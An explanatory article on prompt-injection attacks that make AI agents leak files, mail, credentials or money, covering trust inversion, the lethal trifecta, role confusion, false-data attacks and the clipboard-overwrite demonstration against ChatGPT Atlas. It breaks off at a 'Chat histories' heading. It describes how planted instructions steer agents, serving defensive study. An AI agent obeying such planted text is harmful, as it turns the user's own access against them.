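# Prompt-injection attacks that make an AI agent steal clipboard contents, passwords, files or money

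## AI agents, their access and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system that writes a chatbot's replies, connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a mail account, a file system or a payment service. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions in text that the model will read, to make the model follow them. Because an agent usually works with its user's permissions, the attacker can sometimes read the user's files, collect passwords or spend the user's money without breaking into the user's device.

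### The agent loop

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can take in material from its surroundings, keep track of a task over several turns, make and carry out plans, and change its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. In practice, an agent does these things by running in a loop.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when the local library closes on Saturday and add a reminder to the calendar. The program that runs the model first assembles the context, which is all the text and images given to the model when it chooses its next step. At the start, the context contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request. The model then writes a short piece of text that names a tool and how to use it, in this case to open the library's website.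 The program carries out that step and adds the result, the text of the web page, to the context. The model uses the longer context to produce the next step, which is to create the calendar entry. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer instead of another action.

Chu notes that tool results usually return to the context with no indication of how far the model should trust them. In principle, the developer's instructions outrank those of the business running the agent, which outrank the user's, and anything from the environment ranks last. Most agents in effect treat the environment as if it ranked high. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every attack on the tool layer in the surveyed literature to it. Chu classified the 116 papers alone, so that finding depends on one person's judgment. Even without it, tool results such as the library's page enter the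 same context as the user's request, and models cannot reliably keep the two apart.

The problem is worse for agents because some of their actions can't be undone. If an agent misreads a page, it may send an email before the user notices the mistake, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer.

Many agents save notes from one session for use in another, and a command from a web page can end up in this memory. It may then take effect weeks later, during an unrelated task. Chu points out that no single session then contains evidence of both the injection and the harm.

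### What different agents can reach

The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of deployed products, covered 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five were browser agents and thirteen were enterprise products for automating office work. These categories follow how companies sell the products. For studying theft, it is more useful to group agents by what they can access, and these groups do not match the Index's categories. For example, the Index lists Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a chat application, although a programming agent has access to quite different things from an assistant that answers questions about a calendar.

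A chat assistant with connected accounts can usually access its memory of past conversations and the user's linked mail, calendars and documents. These connections often use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Simon Willison, a software developer who has blogged about these attacks for years, noted in 2025 that the agent in Notion, a workspace for notes and company documents, appeared to offer connections to Gmail, the code host GitHub and the task tracker Jira. Users choose which connections to turn on, but Willison doubts that most of them understand what they are deciding.

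An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can act on pages. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, people use these agents to click, scroll and fill in forms for tasks such as buying limited-release tickets and watching eBay bids. The agents get access to accounts through sessions, the periods in which a site treats a browser as logged in and doesn't ask for a password. An agent inside the user's session at a mail provider can therefore open the mail without knowing the password. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, launched in October 2025 with logged-in and logged-out modes. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended the logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, in a statement that Willison reproduces in *Prompt injection*.

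Browser agents also run with the least supervision. The AI Agent Index rates their autonomy at levels 4 to 5, where the user has little chance to intervene, and chat agents at levels 1 to 3. Developers of browser agents also disclose the least about safety. Cambridge's summary of the Index reports no public information for 64% of browser agents' safety-related fields, compared with 43% for chat agents. Safeguards may still exist where a field is empty, but outsiders cannot check.

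Coding agents read and edit source code and run commands on the programmer's machine. The private data they can access is therefore the code and, often, credentials (secrets that prove identity to a system, such as passwords, access keys and one-time codes). Programmers commonly keep access keys for cloud services in the same folders as the code that uses them. Inside a company, these agents can also reach the live systems that customers depend on.

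Some agents operate a whole computer. Anthropic showed an early version, Claude Computer Use, in October 2024, and Willison described it as a system that the user gives semi-autonomous control of a desktop. By early 2026, Anthropic had added a general office agent, Claude Cowork, to its desktop application, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects to the user's messaging service, had gathered over 114,000 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub within two months. An agent that controls the screen, mouse and keyboard can in principle reach anything a person at the computer could, including open documents, logged-in accounts and the clipboard, which may still hold a copied password.

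### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In each of these attacks, a user gives an agent a task, the agent carries it out with the user's access, and an attacker writes something the agent will read as it works, such as a web page, an email, a product review or a shared document. Untrusted content is anything in the agent's context that someone other than the user or the agent's maker could have written. A planted instruction is a command that an attacker has put in that content.

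Researchers distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker in the direct form as the end user, who types the hostile command into the system. For example, a customer might talk a shop's support bot into revealing internal records. In the indirect form, the attacker is whoever wrote or supplied the outside material the system reads, and the user is normally the victim.

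In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a hypothetical example of indirect prompt injection. A recruiter uses a model to score job applications. One applicant's CV contains a command to approve the candidate, and the model follows it. The applicant doesn't need access to the recruiter's system to do this, because the system will process the CV they wrote.

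The term "prompt injection" is older than AI agents. In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence that contained a command to output something else. The model followed the command, even when the request warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term by analogy with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a program inserts a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text. Others reached the same term independently that year. Within days a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers competed to make it post absurdities. The bot had no access to anything worth stealing, so the attacks caused only embarrassment.

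People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its maker forbids. Willison has argued that this confusion does practical harm, because developers who think prompt injection is only about chatbots giving out napalm recipes will see it as the model maker's problem and won't ask what their own company's mail assistant might do with a customer's inbox. The terms are still used inconsistently. Chhabra and colleagues, for example, treat prompt injection and jailbreaks as one category of threat.

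Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, five months after Willison's post. They observed that people had until then assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. When an application fetches material by itself, an attacker can leave commands where the application is likely to look, without accessing the system directly. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They also listed possible harms, including theft of personal data and credentials, fraud, intrusion and self-spreading messages. Their demonstrations showed that such attacks could work but did not measure how often they succeeded. The list is still relevant. It included an attack on a personal assistant that can read email, look up private data and send messages, at a time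 when hardly anyone had such an assistant.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by the software architect Norm Hardy, describes a related security problem through what Hardy called a "nearly true story". A company that sold time on shared computers offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own home folder, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each customer name a file to receive debugging notes. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

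Hardy could find no faulty line in the code. It was correct when written and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", because it carried one authority from the company and another from the customer. It could not specify which one it was using for a given action. This made it a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Hardy's remedy was for the customer to give the compiler a "capability" instead of a file name. This token would both identify a file and carry the customer's own right to write to it, so a customer with no right to the billing file would have no such token to give.

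An agent that obeys a planted instruction is in much the same position as the compiler. The stranger who planted the instruction has no right to open the user's mailbox, but the agent does. When the agent opens it on the stranger's behalf, the mail provider receives an ordinary request from a logged-in account, and every permission check correctly passes. The usual account protections are designed to keep outsiders out, so they do little to stop the attack.

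David C recommends the confused deputy as a better model for prompt injection than SQL injection. Engineers can repair a classic confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable" because nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Designers should therefore assume that a successful injection can do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. How strongly to take "inherently" is debatable. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a commissioned test in which its coding agent resisted every attack tried, and Willison replied that he would like to see more independent confirmation. Even very strong resistance only reduces how often an agent errs, and what it could do when it errs still depends on the access its user has given it.

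### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explained that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an outgoing channel. An outgoing channel is any way for data to leave the user's control through the agent. Emails and filled-in forms are outgoing channels, and so are plain requests to a web address, because the address itself can carry information. Willison listed more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q, in which researchers had reported such thefts between April 2023 and June 2025.

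People can easily assemble the combination without noticing. A mail account alone supplies private messages, an inbox that any stranger can write to, and a way to send messages. One GitHub connector also supplied all three elements, because it could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish changes. Product makers can close a hole in their own product, but nobody can close one that arises when a user combines tools from several makers.

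Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, that summarises new mail, searches the inbox for background and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam message containing an instruction to collect private mail and forward it to them. The theft can succeed because Email-Bot combines all three abilities it requires, which are reading mail from strangers, accessing private mail and sending messages.

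Any one of three restrictions on Email-Bot can keep the attacker from getting the user's private mail. The bot can process mail only from senders the user trusts, such as close friends, so that the spam never enters its context. It can instead use a test inbox with no real data, in which case it may still obey the spam, but the attacker receives nothing valuable. Or it can keep the real inbox but send messages only to approved recipients or after the user has read the draft. The bot may then still gather private mail, but it can't send it to the attacker without approval.

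Some of these fixes make an assistant much less useful than others. An assistant that ignores strangers cannot summarise a message from a new customer, and one with an empty inbox is of little use to ordinary users. So makers generally cut the outgoing channel. Willison found that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the cases on his list, usually in this way. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says the setting does not keep planted instructions out of the context, and that they can still distort an answer. Meta acknowledges that when users are asked to approve drafts, they may do so without reading them.

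Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session unless a person supervises it. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to "change state or communicate externally". An agent may change its configuration during the session. For example, it can first search the web without access to private data, then permanently disable outside communication before opening internal files. What it read on the web may still mislead it, but it can no longer send anything out.

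### Why a payment needs less

The words "change state" matter because they cover unauthorised payments. Willison's three elements describe data theft, and he has acknowledged that they miss other harms, some of them worse. For example, a user might ask a shopping agent to buy a kettle from a site that has the user's card on file. One seller's listing contains a planted instruction that steers the agent to an overpriced item, and the agent buys it. The agent has revealed no secret to the seller and may never have seen the card number, which the shop stores. The attack needed only untrusted content and an agent with the power to pay.

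Soon after Meta published its rule, Willison objected to its diagram, which labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". He argued that this combination can do harm even when the agent has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that the rule's access condition covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without that access can change only things that do not matter to its user, such as those inside a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

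On Ayzenberg's reading, a payment account is a sensitive system, so the kettle-buying agent has all three of Meta's properties and needs supervision. On Willison's, the agent has only two elements of the lethal trifecta but is still dangerous. They count differently but hardly disagree about what to do. It would be a mistake to treat the lethal trifecta as a complete test and conclude that an agent that cannot leak data is safe to trust with a card. Meta's example of a travel assistant avoids this mistake by requiring the user to approve every reservation and deposit before the agent makes it.

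### Judging how serious a theft is

David C's worst-case assumption sets an upper limit on the harm, and for an agent with broad access that limit is nearly always alarming. Comparing actual attacks requires more specific questions, such as how sensitive the stolen material is. Stuckey's examples of attackers' aims range from biasing an agent's opinion while it shops to extracting private email or credentials. The same clipboard theft can be trivial or serious, depending on whether the clipboard holds a recipe or a bank password.

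Stolen information can also give an attacker access to other things. Willison's example is the password-reset email, which is worthless to read but can let an attacker take over the account. If that account is a mailbox, the attacker can also get reset emails for many other accounts. How private something is often doesn't match how much access it gives. A six-digit login code may let a stranger into everything its owner has, though the code itself reveals nothing about the owner. A letter from a hospital is highly private but usually gives no further access.

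It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A user can change a password or cancel an access key to block further access, but that can't undo the exposure of files the attacker has already read or copied. Whether money can be recovered varies. A shop may refund a mistaken order, but recovering a transfer to a fraudster depends on how the money was sent and how soon somebody noticed. An agent's speed makes it harder to notice in time, since the agent may finish the payment before the user has looked at the screen.

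## Why an agent cannot reliably tell planted commands from real ones

When the agent in the library example opened the library's website, the program running the agent added the page's text to a context that already held the user's request. Prompt injection exploits how the model handles this combined text.

### One sequence of tokens

The program does not give the model separate documents. Before each step it joins the maker's rules, the user's request and any retrieved content end to end into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates what should come next. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write this as a concatenation, $x = s \,\|\, u$, where $s$ stands for the trusted instructions and $u$ for the untrusted content. For an agent that has just fetched a web page,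 it helps to give the user's task its own symbol, $T_u$, and to call the fetched text $o$:

$$x = s \,\|\, T_u \,\|\, o$$

The symbols $T_u$, for the user's task, and $T_m$, for the attacker's task, come from *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In the library example, $T_u$ is to find the Saturday closing time and add a reminder, and $T_m$ might be to forward the user's mail to a stranger. The attacker cannot alter $s$ or $T_u$ and can only replace $o$ with $o'$, a version of the page that also contains text promoting $T_m$. The same model then continues from $s \,\|\, T_u \,\|\, o'$. The attack succeeds if the agent's actions accomplish $T_m$, even if the agent also adds the reminder and the user notices nothing wrong.

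The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, using the same table for the whole sequence. The word "send" therefore starts with the same numbers whether the user or a stranger wrote it. Later calculations add information about a word's position and surroundings, but they also mix information from the different sources. To choose its next action, the model computes weighted sums over the sequence so far, which includes both the user's request and the web page. The page has to contribute to those sums because the agent needs its contents to answer the user, for example to report when a library closes.

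Developers do label the parts, a practice that *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces to users of early language models. Those models continued whatever text they received, so a model given a sum to solve might reply with another sum. Users learned to write "User:" and "Assistant:" before the lines to get an answer. The program now inserts formal markers around the maker's rules, the user's messages, the model's own output and the results from tools. Developers then train the model to respect the ranking Chu describes, in which tool results come last.

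The labels influence what models do, but nothing outside the model's own calculation enforces them. Labeling text as a tool result only makes the model less likely to obey it, whereas an operating system refuses every attempt to write to a read-only file. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends labels and delimiters (characters that mark where one piece of text ends and another begins) as engineering practice but finds that they create no hard security boundary.

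### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a flaw that has a reliable fix. Suppose a shop's website searches its database with the command "find products called" followed by whatever a visitor types in the search box.

Programmers can keep the visitor's text from running as a command by using parameterised queries. The program sends the database a query with a blank where the visitor's text will go, and the database works out the structure of the command before putting the text in the blank. The text can no longer change the command, so the database treats all of it as a product name to search for. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this fix did not depend on getting better at recognising hostile queries.

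David C argued in December 2025 that the fix for SQL injection cannot be applied to language models. A database executes instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. A model does not separate the two, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train it to favour instructions over data, or highlight which passages are data, but in David C's view they are imposing a distinction that the technology itself does not make. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does.

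Another difference is that the database only has to compare the visitor's words with a list of product names, while an agent has to interpret a web page written by a stranger. What the page means should often change what the agent does next. If the library's website reports that the branch is closed for repairs, a good agent will look for another branch or tell the user. Any blank in the request that kept the page's text from affecting the agent's behaviour would also make the page useless.

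Injection attacks took a long time to contain even in systems that can separate code from data. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data overruns its place in memory and the computer runs it as code. They say engineers needed roughly three decades to contain these with layered defences, including memory that refuses to run data and programming languages that rule out the error. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. David C fears that companies are repeating this pattern by putting language models into most of their applications before dealing with injection. They may have no equivalent of the parameterised query, the fix for SQL injection, to adopt afterwards.

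### How models infer who is speaking

A model that obeys a command on a web page might have mistaken it for the user's, or it might have correctly identified its source and followed it anyway. Researchers have moved instructions from one role to another and found that the output often stayed the same, but that result fits both explanations.

Ye and colleagues examined the models' internal activity to find out which was right. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five role labels: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's answer, and tool result. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal state which label surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from differences caused by the labels. They found such differences, so models do register the labels.

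The researchers next gave the probes text whose style did not match its label, and the style almost completely determined the result. In a short conversation about gardening, passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels and 83% with no labels. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as coming from the user, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

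A planted instruction usually sounds like a user's command but is labelled as tool output. To reproduce this mismatch, Ye and colleagues relabelled the user text in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, their probes still scored this text 76% to 88% as user text on average, and never more than 20% as tool output. They call this role confusion. The models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, so text that sounds like the user can gain the user's authority. The probes also rated text as less like the maker's rules the later it appeared, which may explain why long sets of rules become less effective towards the end.

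The team then tested whether role confusion leads to theft. They asked an agent to summarise a web page and let it run commands on a computer that held a file of secrets. The page contained a planted instruction to send the file away, and an attack succeeded only if the agent uploaded the file to an outside server. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Text designed to cause role confusion raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on all the models.

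In a further 1,000 attempts, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. Before the agent wrote anything, they measured how strongly the model represented the command as coming from the user. The agent gave up the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group.

A separate experiment with harmful chat requests makes it less likely that this correlation has some other cause, such as wording that happens to be both user-like and persuasive. When the team rewrote the attack text in a different style but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In another comparison, absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), which is hard to explain if the models' responses depended on the quality of the argument.

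Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks because they have memorised what those attacks look like, and that they do not reliably track where text comes from. The experiments support this for the models involved. But the probes covered only four models, with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the researchers left larger models to future work. Newer models may represent roles more accurately or may just have memorised more attacks, and low success rates for familiar attacks are consistent with either explanation.

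### False data without a command

A model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still be misled about the data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks in which the planted text gives the agent no new task. The agent continues with the user's task but acts on false information that it takes to be reliable.

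Suppose a user asks an agent to send a draft contract to the address in Alice's latest email. The mail program records who sent each message, and the agent has good reason to rely on that record, but a sender can write anything in the body of a message. If the model mistakes part of a stranger's message for the mail program's own record, it may conclude that Alice wrote something she did not. The agent then sends the contract to the stranger while trying to carry out the user's request.

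Choi and colleagues express the difference by dividing the context into instructions $I$, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$. The attacker adds some text $D_A$ to the untrusted data. In an ordinary injection, the model behaves almost as if $D_A$ belonged to the instructions:

$$\mathrm{LLM}\bigl(I, (D_T,\, D_U \| D_A)\bigr) \approx \mathrm{LLM}\bigl(I \| D_A, (D_T,\, D_U)\bigr)$$

In a false-data attack, it behaves almost as if $D_A$ belonged to the trusted data:

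$$\mathrm{LLM}\bigl(I, (D_T,\, D_U \| D_A)\bigr) \approx \mathrm{LLM}\bigl(I, (D_T \| D_A,\, D_U)\bigr)$$

A false-data attack is worse than an ordinary lie on a web page. A wrong closing time on a library's website would mislead a person as well as an agent. In a false-data attack, the agent treats the attacker's words as the software's own records, such as who wrote a comment or which button is which. The researchers used this to make browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click on things the attacker had chosen, and to make coding agents treat a stranger's comment as if a project's maintainer had written it.

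Many existing defences try to stop the model from treating untrusted text as an instruction, so they are poorly suited to stopping attacks that use false data instead of commands. Against the strongest defences the researchers tested, planted commands succeeded 0% to 0.7% of the time, while false data succeeded 50% of the time in the worst case. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew how the agent arranges its data. Before submitting the paper, they reported the flaws to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which acknowledged the reports, and to Nanobrowser, which makes a browser agent and had not replied.

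### A to-do list that other people can edit

An agent cannot simply obey the user and ignore every instruction it finds in content, because the user may ask it to follow some of those instructions. For example, a user might tell an agent to carry out the to-do list in the team's shared planning document. The tasks are to book a meeting room for Thursday, email the agenda to the team, and send a copy of the customer list to an outside consultant. All three are commands in a document that other people can edit, so an agent that ignored every command in content would do none of them.

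The same problem often comes up in less obvious ways. A library's website may tell visitors to choose a branch before it shows opening hours, and an agent looking up those hours has to comply to finish its task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore describes a harder job for the software, which must find the instructions inside the data and then decide which to follow.

Obeying the whole list is no better, because anyone who can edit the document could then use everything the agent can reach. An item's location doesn't help the agent choose which ones to obey, since the request for a room and the request for customer data are in the same list and look alike. The agent needs to work out who wrote each item and whether the user meant to let that person decide the matter.

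*AttriGuard*, a defence that checks whether the user's request or outside text is driving an action, deliberately excludes cases where the user authorises a file to determine the agent's actions completely. He and colleagues reason that an attacker who can edit such a file needs no trickery and can simply add an item. The agent knows whose words it is reading and does what the user said, so the error, if there is one, is in how much the user delegated.

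Most requests delegate less than this. One example from He and colleagues is a user who asks an agent to read a web page, then email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page can legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but it has no authority to make the agent write to Carol or delete old messages. The to-do list request can reasonably be read in a similar way. Taken literally, it lets anyone who can edit the list have the agent send customer data outside the company, but the user probably meant to delegate only the team's routine chores.

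In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss sellers who write their own product pages and state the general principle that permission to publish content does not imply authority to direct the user's agent. A stricter version, which David C repeats from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model handling a party's information should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the agent could book the room for a colleague who is allowed to book rooms, but it could not send a customer list that the colleague has no right to open. The rule may forbid too much, because people often give an agent a shared list precisely because some of the tasks need their own access.

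To apply either principle, the agent must also know who wrote what. A document's edit history might show this, but the false-data attacks work by making the model misread that kind of record.

Even a trivial task can have unclear limits. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test in which James Howard and a collaborator asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, to prepare complete answer sheets for a five-question algebra quiz. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that did not appear on the printed page. Both assistants recognised that the document was odd but still solved the extra problem, correctly. The trial was small and harmless, and a teacher who asked for complete answers might even have approved. But the file had added to the work without the teacher's knowledge, and an assistant that accepts an extra algebra problem this way might also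 accept other hidden tasks.

Attackers can exploit this uncertainty by making a planted instruction look like routine work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. A filter for such messages has to do something close to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The request to send the consultant a customer list could have the same wording whether it is fraudulent or genuine.

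### Whether the flaw is permanent

Security researchers disagree about whether this weakness will last as long as language models do. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that it will, because it is structural. Models process sequences of tokens and have no mechanism for marking how much privilege a token carries. Attackers can copy any special characters that developers use to separate trusted text, and can claim any priority that developers give to certain instructions. Attackers also exploit the same ability that makes the models useful, which is following instructions in ordinary language, so a filter strict enough to stop every hostile instruction would reject legitimate ones as well.

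Pant and colleagues try to turn this into a proof. Suppose that a perfect observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both sources are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^\star = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 when they are distributed identically and 1 when they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.98, for example, even the best observer errs 1% of the time, and the error reaches zero only if the overlap disappears. Untrusted text also feeds into the decisions about which tools to use, and training can cover only finitely many of the endless ways to encode a message. The researchers therefore conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

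The proof shows less than that conclusion suggests. Overlap is certain for single words, because the same words occur in rules and on web pages. Pant and colleagues assume that it also occurs in the later stages of the calculation, which take context into account. The assumption is plausible, especially given the evidence of role confusion, but the formula sets no minimum for the error, which could be one in a billion. The proof also defines protection unusually, requiring a model's decisions to stay the same when someone encodes the same content differently. A model that obeyed every planted command, in every encoding, would meet that requirement. The theorem therefore rules out a certain kind of guarantee, but we can learn little from it about how often a thief would succeed.

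The proof also applies only to models that process trusted and untrusted text together. Pant and colleagues exclude designs with separate channels for the two, and systems in which an outside program decides whether an action may go ahead. So even if the proof is right, it shows that the flaw is permanent only in one kind of design. Changing the design would not remove every danger, though. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that hostile data could still corrupt the details of an agent's actions even if developers fully separated instructions from data.

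Even pessimists are unsure how much better training could help. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security in January 2026, Schneier and Raghavan called prompt injection "an unsolvable problem". But they acknowledged that scientists do not know how much of it is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them. They attribute the models' overconfidence and eagerness to please to training choices that companies could change.

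Training has since made models much better at resisting planted commands. Anthropic reported that, among its safety tests on agents, Claude Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In an open challenge relayed by Willison (2026), people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on an older Anthropic model, and none extracted its secret. In July, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that prevention is impossible in the general case but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

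The best argument for training is that an agent doesn't have to be immune to be worth trusting. Companies employ customer service workers without proof that they will never fall for a false refund claim, and limit how much each can refund. OpenAI draws this comparison and expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does. In December 2025 the company also conceded that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The two statements are compatible because a model could be harder to fool than any employee and still have no hard boundary between instructions and data.

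The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. One good reason to be wary of it is that people differ in what they fall for, while many agents run on the same model, so text that fools one agent may well fool others. In the benchmark that Schneier quoted, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate held outside the test, an attacker whose page reached a million such agents would succeed about 2,000 times.

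Training a model to be suspicious also has a drawback. Ye and colleagues point out that a model which resists theft by distrusting every request to upload a file will distrust the user's own requests too. The model, rather than the user, then decides what anyone should be allowed to do. A model that could correctly identify who gave each command would not face this trade-off, but whether training can produce one is still unknown.

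On present evidence, nobody can guarantee the safety of a model that processes all its text together, but injections' success rate can still fall much further. A rate of one in a thousand may be fine for an assistant that drafts replies but far too high for one that can empty a bank account. Willison was impressed that the 6,000 emails failed, but he still would not recommend deploying a system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

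## Theft of clipboard contents, chat histories and files

A computer's clipboard stores whatever the user last copied, which is usually much less than a chat history or a folder of documents contains. Researchers have made agents send chats and files to an attacker. The main public demonstration involving a clipboard worked differently and did not steal anything by itself.

### What a clipboard may hold

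People copy text that is too long or awkward to retype, such as web addresses, parcel numbers and paragraphs from a report. They copy passwords, bank account numbers and login codes for the same reason. The screen normally doesn't show what is on the clipboard, and most people forget what they last copied.

A password stolen from the clipboard is often useless to an attacker who doesn't know which account it opens. But some systems give access to more than the last item copied on one device. Windows has an optional clipboard history, and Apple's devices can share a clipboard between a phone and a laptop. The copied items may include a site's address, a username and a password, because someone logging in may copy them one after another. Many password managers erase a copied password from the clipboard after a short time, but this helps only if the theft happens after that.

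Leaking an account number is less dangerous than leaking a password, since people give out account numbers to receive money. But the number is more useful to a fraudster who also knows the owner's name and bank, because they can then write a convincing message that claims to come from that bank.

### Overwriting the clipboard in ChatGPT Atlas

An attacker can read a user's clipboard to steal the information on it, or overwrite the clipboard so that the user's next paste inserts something the attacker chose.

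In October 2025, the day after OpenAI launched the ChatGPT Atlas browser, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted a demonstration of an overwriting attack against it. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025), Pliny altered a website so that pressing any of its buttons would put a phishing link, the address of a fake site that collects login details, on the clipboard. When the Atlas agent pressed a button, the link replaced whatever its user had copied.

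At that point nothing has left the computer. The attack succeeds only if the user pastes the link, perhaps into the address bar of a new tab, and doesn't notice that the site is an imitation. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) notes that such a site could collect login details, including the codes that many services ask for after the password. Android Authority also lists card numbers among the information at risk. The user would have to enter this information on the fake site, because the attack itself did not collect any.

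According to Pliny, the trick worked because the agent never received the text that went onto the clipboard. It only pressed a button, as browser agents do all the time. OpenAI had evidently trained the agent to recognise planted instructions in the text it handles, but this attack doesn't depend on the model mistaking a stranger's command for its user's. A model that resisted every planted instruction could still be vulnerable to it.

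Websites could change a visitor's clipboard long before AI browsers existed, which is how "copy" buttons work. A person who presses a strange button has some reason to be suspicious, but when an agent presses it, the user may not know that anything happened. Pliny thought the danger was greatest for people who copy and paste habitually, for example in coding, data entry, banking and trading.

OpenAI responded to Nolan's request for comment by pointing to a general statement on prompt injection by its security chief, Dane Stuckey. He described attack detection, rapid response systems, the logged-out mode and a "Watch Mode" intended to keep users alert while the agent works on sensitive sites, but did not address the clipboard specifically. Logged-out mode would probably help little here, because it limits what the agent can reach during the task, while the harm comes later, when the user pastes.

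The evidence for the attack is one hacker's post and video. Neither outlet reports any victims or how many attempts succeeded, so the demonstration establishes little more than that overwriting was possible in that version of Atlas.

### Reading the clipboard

None of this is evidence that an agent has read a clipboard and sent the contents to a stranger, and neither are the better-documented thefts of 2025 and 2026. In those demonstrations, Grok leaked a conversation, Notion's agent leaked a client list and Claude Cowork leaked a file, but none of the stolen data came from the clipboard.

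The concern that an agent could be made to steal clipboard contents is an inference from what agents can access. An agent that controls the keyboard can paste, and pasted text enters its context like any other text. If the agent can also send data out, a planted instruction could in principle make it leak that text. Browser agents may face an obstacle, because browsers generally restrict websites more tightly from reading the clipboard than from writing to it. Whether an agent could get past that restriction on its user's behalf would depend on the product.

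Criminals want clipboard contents, and Android Authority notes that one established form of clipboard attack uses malware on the victim's computer. Theft by an agent is therefore plausible, but these cases don't show whether anyone has done it. Reports that cite the Atlas demonstration as clipboard theft are describing a different attack.

### Chat histories

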